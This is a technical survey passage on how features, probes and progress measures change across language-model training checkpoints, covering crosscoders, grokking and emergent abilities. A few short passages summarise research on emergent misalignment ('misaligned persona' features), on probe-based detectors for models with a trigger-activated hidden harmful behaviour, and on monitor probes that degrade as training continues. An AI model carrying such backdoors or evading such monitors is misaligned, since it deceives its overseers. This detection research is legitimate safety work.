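Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If we train one on each of two checkpoints, feature 17 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 17 in the other. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. Deciding which features at two checkpoints are the same is called the correspondence problem.

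One solution is to pair features that respond to the same tokens. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) instead starts training each dictionary from the previous checkpoint's dictionary. A crosscoder makes both steps unnecessary by fitting all the checkpoints together.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through every checkpoint. If aₜ(x) is the activation vector of checkpoint t at token x, their crosscoder calculates

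f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ

Here f(x) is the list of feature activations, σ sets the weak ones to zero, and âₜ(x) is the reconstruction. Each checkpoint has its own encoder Eₜ and decoder Dₜ, while b and cₜ are constants. Because all checkpoints share f(x), each feature keeps the same number throughout training. Column i of Dₜ, written dᵢ,ₜ, is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t.

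Training the crosscoder minimises

Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ,ₜ‖)

The squared differences measure the reconstruction error. The sum multiplied by λ is a penalty for using features, where Ω roughly counts the active ones. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations of some checkpoint, this penalty shrinks its direction at that checkpoint towards zero. The length ‖dᵢ,ₜ‖, called the decoder norm, therefore measures how strong the feature is at checkpoint t.

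Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at some token, and its decoder direction is (0.1, 0) at an early checkpoint and (0.6, 0.8) at a late one. The feature adds (0.2, 0) to the early reconstruction and (1.2, 1.6) to the late one. Its decoder norm has grown from 0.1 to 1, and its direction has turned by 53 degrees.

Ge and colleagues checked the decoder norm as a measure by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. The norm is therefore a good guide to how easily a probe can detect a feature, though the network may not use everything a probe can detect.

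### When features form

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features were already present in the randomly initialized network. These weakened and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly.

Features usually lasted once they formed. Most were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Since only 66% of the checkpoints came from step 1,000 or later, a typical feature that formed at step 1,000 was present for nearly all the rest of training. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that detect repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model grade the complexity of 100 features. More complex features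 tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so the timing of the peak accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

The loss falls fastest before most of these features exist. To find out what the network was learning then, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. The predictions soon matched both, and the loss approached the lowest value achievable using only these frequencies. Ge and colleagues call this period the statistical learning phase and the one after it the feature learning phase. They found a similar transition in two more runs of Pythia-160M with different random seeds and in a GPT-2 model.

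Feature directions also changed around step 1,000, becoming almost perpendicular to their earlier directions, and then kept rotating more slowly. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* likewise found that directions kept drifting after features had a recognisable meaning, and fully stabilised only late in training. A feature can therefore keep responding to the same things while its direction changes.

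### What a feature contributes to a task

To estimate a feature's effect on behaviour, Ge and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk". Their score m was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. A feature's contribution is approximately

[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)] × ∂m/∂fᵢ

where x and x′ are the two prompts. If a feature has an activation of 3 for "teachers" and 0 for "teacher", and each unit raises the score by 0.2, it contributes 0.6. The gradient can change between the two prompts, so Ge and colleagues averaged it over ten points, much as Mode Dynamics adds up effects along a path.

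They then tested the features with the largest contributions. Removing a few tens of them disrupted verb agreement at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only a few tens restored it. Random features had far less effect. The method worked less well when the model had to identify who receives something. For example, if a sentence names two people and one of them hands over a drink, the model has to complete it with the other person's name. On this task, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

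The features the model used for verb agreement also changed. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk", and the largest contribution shifted among three features. A model can therefore keep performing the same task while the features it uses change.

*Crosscoding Through Time* measured similar contributions in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much setting its activation to zero would lower the probability of the correct word relative to the wrong one. They calculated what share of the feature's total effect occurred at each checkpoint. For example, effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints give shares of 10%, 30% and 60%. The calculation ignores signs, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another has equal shares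 at both.

The researchers compared these shares with decoder norms by removing important features one at a time and measuring the effect at pairs of checkpoints. In Pythia, the relative sizes of the effects had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the shares and 0.79 with the decoder norms. For one pair of early checkpoints, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.32. The decoder norm can therefore be a poor guide to when the model begins to use a feature.

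BLOOM was trained on many languages, and its early features for verb agreement often responded to only one of them. Later features more often worked across languages. Between 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, the most important features for different languages came to overlap substantially more, especially among languages written in Latin script. Accuracy hardly changed over the same period. Most of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

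### Fifty persistent features

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) argue that a small group of early features organises many of the others. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at four layers of each model. They paired features between checkpoints if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

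They then looked for broad features, whose activity overlapped that of many narrower ones, and kept those they could trace through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. This left 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. By the end of training, chains of overlapping activity connected these features to 64% of all active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one.

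Stecher and colleagues tested the importance of the persistent features by removing them all at once from every layer studied. They ran two controls. One removed a similar number of broad features that had not persisted, and the other removed features that were active about as often but had no narrower features linked to them. The table gives the increase in loss.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
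|---|---|---|
| Broad and persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| No narrower features linked to them | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Persistent features mattered most in both models, although removing features one at a time had shown no clear difference between broad and narrow ones. In the smaller model, the evidence that persistence matters is weak, because the 95% intervals for the two groups of broad features overlap widely (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). The difference is clearer in the larger model, but features with no narrower ones linked to them mattered more than broad features that had not persisted, so being broad was not enough to make a feature important.

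The features that most affected the loss had little clear meaning. Stecher and colleagues split the 51 features in Pythia-160M by how clearly a language model could label them. Removing the 19 with the least clear labels, many of which responded to broken characters and text fragments, raised the loss by 0.91. Removing the other 32, which included features for causal nouns and for words such as "although", raised it by only 0.001. Most of the effect in this model therefore seems to come from low-level text processing.

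Stecher and colleagues report that 73% of the persistent features in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were present by step 1,000. To count as persistent, a feature must be present at four of the six checkpoints, so it must appear by step 40,000, which favours early features. They note that the share present at step 1,000 rises to 100% if they require all six, but it must, because step 1,000 is one of the six.

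They also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist. Given one feature that would persist and one that wouldn't, their classifier ranked the persistent one higher about 80% of the time. But persistent features were so rare that only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest in Pythia-160M persisted.

Finally, they replaced the directions of the persistent features in the finished models with the same features' directions from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than removing the features altogether did. The tokens that activated these features had largely settled by step 1,000, but the features' directions had not, which fits the drift that Ge and colleagues found.

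### How one direction reaches many features

Suppose the network reads feature j by projecting its activations onto a unit vector eⱼ. If an adapter adds s times its write vector b to those activations, the reading changes by s(eⱼ · b), so only features exactly perpendicular to b stay the same. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude, so one write vector slightly changes almost every feature and has larger effects on those whose directions are close to its own.

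Superposition makes some of this spillover unavoidable. The table shows three features that share a plane, and how much each reading changes when we move the activations by one unit.

| Feature | Direction | Move along feature 1 | Move at right angles to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.6 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | +0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −1 |

Strengthening feature 1 also strengthens its neighbour, feature 2. Minegishi and colleagues described this kind of spillover in 2026. We can avoid strengthening feature 2 by moving along (0.6, −0.8) instead, but then feature 3 falls by more than feature 1 rises. No movement in this plane leaves both features 2 and 3 unchanged.

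Spillover doesn't always affect behaviour. If a feature has no effect until its reading reaches 0.5, raising the reading from 0 to 0.1 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 makes the feature active. The same small movement can change the network's behaviour on some inputs and not on others.

The read vector a determines which inputs cause these changes. If an activation is the sum of its features, each with activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, then a rank-1 adapter that reads and writes activations in the same space changes feature j by

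(eⱼ · b) × Σᵢ fᵢ(a · dᵢ)

times the adapter's scale. The effect of any feature i on any feature j is therefore a product of two overlaps. With 16,384 features there are about 268 million such effects, but two lists of 16,384 overlaps determine them all. When the write vector turns, it changes one whole list at once. The formula covers only the adapter's direct effect, which later layers can amplify, cancel or spread to other features.

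*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that training on different narrow harmful tasks produces similar weight updates that share low-dimensional subspaces. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features. The feature for a toxic persona controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. A few shared weight directions may therefore strengthen a few general features. Confirming this would require moving a model along the shared directions and checking that these features become stronger.

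### Does an adapter create new features?

An adapter might only strengthen or weaken features that the model already has, or it might add new ones. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* tested this on Gemma-2-9B with adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32, trained on 10,000 instructions. At six layers, the study subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's and tried to rebuild the differences with a dictionary of 16,384 features from the original model.

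The errors were larger than the differences for every rank and layer, with error-to-difference ratios from 1.13 to 2.46. Predicting no difference would have given a ratio of 1. New dictionaries trained on the differences had ratios of 0.34 to 0.65 on held-out text, so the differences had structure that a dictionary could learn.

However, the original dictionary could fail to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations even if the adapter added no new features, because researchers had trained it on full activations. If an existing feature rises from 5 to 5.5, the difference contains only 0.5 of that feature, and a dictionary that ignores activations below 1 would miss the change. If the feature weakens, the difference is negative, which a dictionary with only positive activations can't represent. The dictionary also adds a constant suited to full activations. A fairer test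 would reconstruct both models' full activations and then subtract one reconstruction from the other.

The study also compared each new feature's direction with its closest match in the original dictionary. The median cosine was about 0.066. The best match among 16,384 random directions in this space would have about the same cosine, so a typical new feature matched the original dictionary no better than chance. The paper instead compares the median with an expected value of about zero, which is the average for one random pair.

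This is consistent with new features, but it could also mean that many of the new dictionary's directions barely moved from their random starting values. Each new dictionary had 16,384 features, of which only about 10 to 42 were active for a typical token. Comparing only the features that were active often enough to be trained would help tell these explanations apart.

### Following weights and features in the same run

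He and colleagues come close to connecting weight movement with feature change in a single run. They studied the readout, the matrix that turns a language model's final activations into logits. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row w in this matrix, and its logit is h · w, where h is the final activation vector. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

so the model can change its prediction because its activations have changed, because its readout has changed, or both. At step 1,000, for instance, Pythia-1B preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". With the same activations and the readout from the end of training, it preferred "are".

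He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the rows of this matrix instead of on activations. Each of its features describes a group of tokens whose rows share a direction, so the feature affects all those tokens' logits together. In three Pythia models, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, a period that includes when Ge and colleagues saw features form in the middle layers.

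To find out which of these features mattered for verb agreement, He and colleagues chose eight using half of their test sentences, then tested them on the other half. Removing the eight cut accuracy from 90% to 49%, about chance, while keeping only those eight gave 94%. Removing random features of similar size and frequency left accuracy at 93%. The eight features therefore determined the choice of verb in this test. But the test combined activations from step 1,000 with a reconstruction of the final readout, which were never used together during training.

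He and colleagues also trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The typical feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06. Each setting had only one run, but the consistent order suggests that how fast the readout's weights change determines when its features develop.

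These are features of the readout's weights, not of the activations in earlier layers. A more complete test would follow a rank-1 adapter and train a crosscoder on the model's activations from the same run. Researchers could use the overlaps between the adapter's vectors and the crosscoder's features to predict which features should change when the write vector turns, then test the prediction by putting an earlier write vector back into a later checkpoint.

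### When the apparent change comes from the dictionary

A feature can seem to appear or disappear because of how researchers fitted the dictionary. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found that the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The model's loss kept improving during this period, so it had not lost hundreds of features that it needed. The layer's activations had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the dictionary could no longer represent them. Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average, and ten times as much dictionary training made little difference.

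The choice of checkpoints can also make features appear to fade. He et al. classified 24% of the readout features in Pythia-1B as peaking early and then fading. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, this share fell to 0.02%. Most of the apparent fading therefore depended on including checkpoints from when the network had barely begun to train.

Crosscoders can also split one lasting feature into several. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text, each active during a different part of training. At almost any checkpoint after step 2,000 there was only one such feature, but larger dictionaries divided that period among more of them. When one replaced another, a slight change in which tokens activated the feature may have looked like one feature disappearing and a new one forming. Matching features across separate dictionaries has a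 similar problem. With a cut-off of 0.5, a correlation of 0.51 counts as one feature and 0.49 as two.

Rotations are difficult to interpret because all the feature directions in a layer can turn together without changing what the network computes, if later layers adjust to match. He and colleagues found that correcting for such a rotation can reverse a result. On activations from step 1,000, the final readout raised verb-agreement accuracy from 80% to 93%. After they rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy was only 57%. To separate a feature's own drift from the shared rotation, researchers could estimate the rotation from half of the features and measure how much the other half still move after removing it.

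A dictionary may also fit some checkpoints better than others. *Crosscoding Through Time* replaced Pythia-1B's activations with reconstructions from a three-checkpoint crosscoder, which raised the loss by 0.03 at the earliest checkpoint and 0.54 at the final one. The difference is partly because a well-trained model has more performance to lose, but the dictionary could also be missing features that matter late in training.

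A control like the one Thomas used for gradient subspaces would show how much apparent change to expect when the network itself has not changed. Researchers would train two dictionaries on the same checkpoint, using different random seeds and text samples, and match their features by the usual rule. If 30% of the features had no match, then finding 35% unmatched between two different checkpoints would be little evidence that the network had changed.

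## What can probes and progress measures show across checkpoints?

A dictionary of features has to cover everything in a layer's activations, which makes it hard to match features between checkpoints. A probe tests for a single property that researchers choose in advance, such as whether a word is a noun, so they can run the same test at every checkpoint. Like a probe's score, a progress measure is a single number, but researchers derive it from an analysis of the mechanism the network uses to perform a task, and it tracks that mechanism as it forms.

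### What a probe's accuracy means

To train a linear probe, researchers run examples labelled for some property through a frozen network and record an activation vector h for each one. They then adjust a matrix W and a vector b until the largest entry of Wh + b usually corresponds to the right label, and test the probe on new examples. If the probe does well, a linear rule can recover the property from the activations, but the network may not use that property. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

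Recovering the information is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, which doesn't require explaining how a behaviour works. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. It used one direction, the difference between average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Its AUROC was above 99%, meaning a triggered prompt scored higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time (chance would be 50%).

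A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Most words usually have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise individual words can memorise their tags. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

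| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but could memorise most of the random ones. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones, can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer may have done better only because it makes individual words easier to recognise, and two checkpoints can differ in the same way.

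However, high accuracy on a control task can reflect the activations as well as the probe, because random tags depend only on which word is present, and activations usually contain that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although another test in the same paper suggested that this probe was highly selective.

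A control task should also preserve the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position to control for this. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they detected more than position.

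### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether behaviour changes. If a probe reads along direction w, then

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

is the activation without its component along w. For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), this gives (1, −1), which the probe reads as zero.

Removing one direction rarely erases a property, because a second probe can often find it along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) kept training probes and removing their directions until a new linear probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. They removed the directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.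 BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase, but removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information harmed them far more than the control did, so the predictions depended on it. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the harm from removal.

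Elazar and colleagues concluded that grammatical relations matter too, but their evidence is weak. Removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing any 738 leaves almost nothing. BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When they hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing grammatical relations cut accuracy from 57% to 5%, and so did removing random directions. Removing phrase starts with the word hidden lowered accuracy by less than a point.

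If removing a property from a layer's activations doesn't hurt performance, the network may still use that property. It may have done so in an earlier layer, or it may hold a second copy in a form that linear probes can't find. Activation patching tests whether the component that a probe reads is enough to affect behaviour, by copying that component from one input to another and checking whether the output changes to match the copied property.

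### Fixed and retrained probes

Suppose that early in training a network represents plural nouns as (1, 0) and singular nouns as (−1, 0), and later as (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe that reads the first number separates plural from singular perfectly at the early checkpoint. At the later checkpoint it outputs zero for every noun, although the activations contain the same information. A probe retrained on the later checkpoint would separate them perfectly again.

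Retraining has the opposite weakness, because the new probe can adapt to each checkpoint's representations. If its accuracy rises from 80% to 90% between two checkpoints while control accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, selectivity stays at 20 points. The network may only have made words easier to tell apart, without learning anything new about the property. The table shows how to combine the results.

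| Fixed probe | Retrained probe | Control task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Low accuracy | The information is there, in much the same directions |
| Fails | Works | Low accuracy | The information is there, but its directions have moved |
| Fails | Works | High accuracy | Unclear, since the new probe may have learned the task itself |
| Fails | Fails | Low accuracy | The information is gone, or a linear probe can no longer recover it |

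To find out when information becomes available, researchers should retrain the probe at every checkpoint and run a control task each time. They also need to compare the results with an untrained network, because a probe can recover a lot of information from a network with random weights. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "decodable" if a probe can extract it, and "emergent" from pretraining only if the probe does better than on an untrained network with the same architecture. Researchers should keep the probe fixed to test whether a monitor will keep working as training continues. They need a removal experiment at each checkpoint to find out when the network starts to use the information.

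*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared both kinds of probe as a model was trained to code with reinforcement learning. The fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the retrained probes' score fell to 0.792. The paper warns against attributing half of the loss to moving directions and half to missing information. A retrained probe might, for example, use other clues to make up for lost information.

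Fixed probes can fail quickly as training continues. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), their accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Correcting for a rotation of the activations recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along about 16 to 64 dimensions, so the drift was fairly low-dimensional. The paper recommends recalibrating any monitor that runs while a model is still training.

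Other fixed probes remain useful for much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would succeed on benchmark questions. A probe trained at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while another type's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Predicting success may be an unusually stable task, because questions that are hard at one checkpoint tend to be hard at the next.

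The result also depends on which token positions the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes for a text's authorship changed little when they read the text's own tokens. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even retrained probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. When the researchers copied activations between the two versions of a model, those from positions after the text transferred the change in how well the model judged authorship, from the middle layers onwards. Post-training had mostly changed how the models used the information, which a probe on the text alone would have missed.

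### What language models learn first

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, used these methods to study when a language model acquires different kinds of knowledge. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. They tested grammar with linear probes and with the model's own predictions, checking, for instance, whether it scored "Aaron broke the unicycle" higher than "Aaron broken the unicycle". For facts, common sense and reasoning, they used only the model's predictions, such as how it filled in the blank in "You can use [blank] to bathe your dog".

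| Knowledge | Result |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 97% of the improvement in the linear probes came in the first 20% of training |
| Facts and common sense | Most tests took over half of training to reach 97% of their best score |
| Reasoning | Mostly not learned |

RoBERTa did no better than guessing on a reasoning test about the relative size of objects. On another, about whether things are always or never true, it did best before training began. RoBERTa is small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about whether today's language models learn to reason. The result for grammar is more convincing because the probes and the model's own predictions mostly agreed.

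The order in which a model learns grammar and facts may depend less on the kind of knowledge than on how often the model sees it. Almost every sentence gives evidence about verb agreement, while few mention any given person's birthplace. Barez and colleagues report that corpus frequency is the main predictor of when language models learn individual words. Liu and colleagues found much the same order when they changed the subject matter and amount of training text, but neither change makes facts as common as grammar.

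*Crosscoding Through Time* found that the most important features after 1 billion and 4 billion training tokens mainly detected suffixes, irregular plurals and similar patterns. By 286 billion tokens, more of them detected named entities, nouns derived from verbs, and the vocabulary of technical writing. Some simple features, such as those for line breaks, lasted throughout. These labels cover only the top features at a few checkpoints, so they don't show exactly when the change happened.

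### How a network learned to add on a circle

Unlike a probe, a progress measure requires an account of how the network computes the property being tracked. The best-known example comes from grokking, the delayed generalisation that Xu also studied. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to generalise to the rest.

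The finished network adds numbers as one adds hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 + 8 is a turn of 210 degrees followed by one of 240. The total is 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network carries this out in three steps:

1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is a frequency.
2. It combines the two numbers, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
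3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

With only one frequency, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. For k = 1, it scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network instead used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

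Nanda and colleagues supported this account with interventions. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Each frequency needs a sine and a cosine, so the network's final layer should depend on ten directions in its neurons' activations. Removing those ten directions made the network perform worse than if it had treated all answers as equally likely.

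### Three phases behind one jump

They then turned two of these interventions into progress measures and applied them to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it measures how well the clock method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network can do by memorisation.

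| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses barely change, so an ordinary loss curve doesn't reveal that the network is changing. The excluded loss rises, which shows that the network increasingly relies on the clock method, even for pairs it has already memorised.

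The network switches to the clock method because of weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights. Both methods fit the training pairs, but the clock method can do so with smaller weights. In these experiments, networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and they took much longer to grok with less weight decay.

The network can still get new pairs wrong while the memorised part is strong. Suppose that, for a new pair, the clock method puts the right answer 3 points ahead of a wrong one, but the memorised part puts the wrong answer 5 points ahead. The network then outputs the wrong answer. If the first lead grows to 4 points and the second shrinks to 3, it outputs the right one. Test accuracy can therefore jump during cleanup, although the clock method formed earlier.

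Nanda and colleagues could calculate both measures only after they had found the five frequencies in the finished network, and another training run might produce different ones. They also measured how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies, which they could do without knowing which ones would matter. But this number rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping. They acknowledge having no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

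Barez and colleagues add that the quantitative results may not carry over to language models, whose training differs in the amount of data, weight decay and the number of passes through the data. But they cite a similar sequence in masked language models like BERT, where attention patterns that follow grammar appeared before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement.

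### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

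If a model has to produce five digits and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, p⁵ rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when GPT-3 models did arithmetic, accuracy on long answers seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. A larger test set showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

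If a benchmark counts an answer as correct only when an underlying score passes a threshold, the result can jump while the score rises steadily. This argument was made about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether continuous metrics remove the effect within training runs. They compared benchmark scores with pretraining loss at each checkpoint of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, all three models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability they assigned to the correct answer, which is a continuous metric, showed the same threshold. The scores then climbed gradually, so this is better evidence for a delayed start than for a sudden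 jump.

Another continuous metric, the Brier score, improved even before the threshold. It sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore improve without the model getting any better at identifying the answer. This weakens one of the arguments against emergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that jumps in another family of models disappeared under the Brier score.

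According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), multiple-choice accuracy is also hard to predict because it depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If the correct option rises from 20% to 30% while a wrong one rises from 15% to 35%, the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, even though it now gives the right one more probability.

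Defenders of emergence also point out that some jumps still appear when the metric is changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols among the tasks where this happens. It also questions the formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to detect emergence, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted as emergent.

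Differences between training runs can also create jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers, changing only the random seed among models of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful runs grew fairly steadily with size, but anyone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump from failure to success. The two groups remained when they measured a continuous loss, so the split wasn't due to a threshold.

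They found a similar split in 80 copies of a language model with half a billion weights, after resetting each copy's last layer and retraining it on text that included some MMLU questions. Here, the groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. These experiments compare finished models, so they don't show whether any one run changed abruptly.

Some changes within a run are abrupt even on a continuous scale. POLCA detected hidden breakthroughs of this kind in the loss on groups of examples, and the test loss of Nanda and colleagues' network dropped suddenly along with its errors. But the clock method had been forming in that network for thousands of epochs by then, so a sudden drop in a continuous metric doesn't show that the mechanism appeared suddenly.

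## Can the path so far predict or change what a network learns next?

Progress measures such as restricted loss describe a mechanism that researchers have already found in a finished network. It is harder to predict partway through a run what the network will learn next, or to change what it learns by altering one thing. Researchers have tried both, but most of the successful predictions cover only the rest of the same run.

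### Forking a run

In a forked-run experiment, researchers copy a checkpoint and continue training the copies with one factor changed, such as the data, the learning rate or whether the weights can move along a certain direction. The copies share everything up to the fork, so later differences must come from the changed factor or from chance. To measure the effect of chance, researchers should also train some copies that differ only in the order of their training data. If three such copies end with accuracies of 79%, 82% and 85%, a changed copy that reaches 84% is not evidence that the change had an effect, because its accuracy falls within the range that chance alone produced.

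Two copies can have the same accuracy and still have ended up in different places. Linear mode connectivity compares their final weights, θ₁ and θ₂ (here a "mode" is a trained solution, not a direction of movement). Researchers measure the loss at points along the straight line between them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α from 0 to 1

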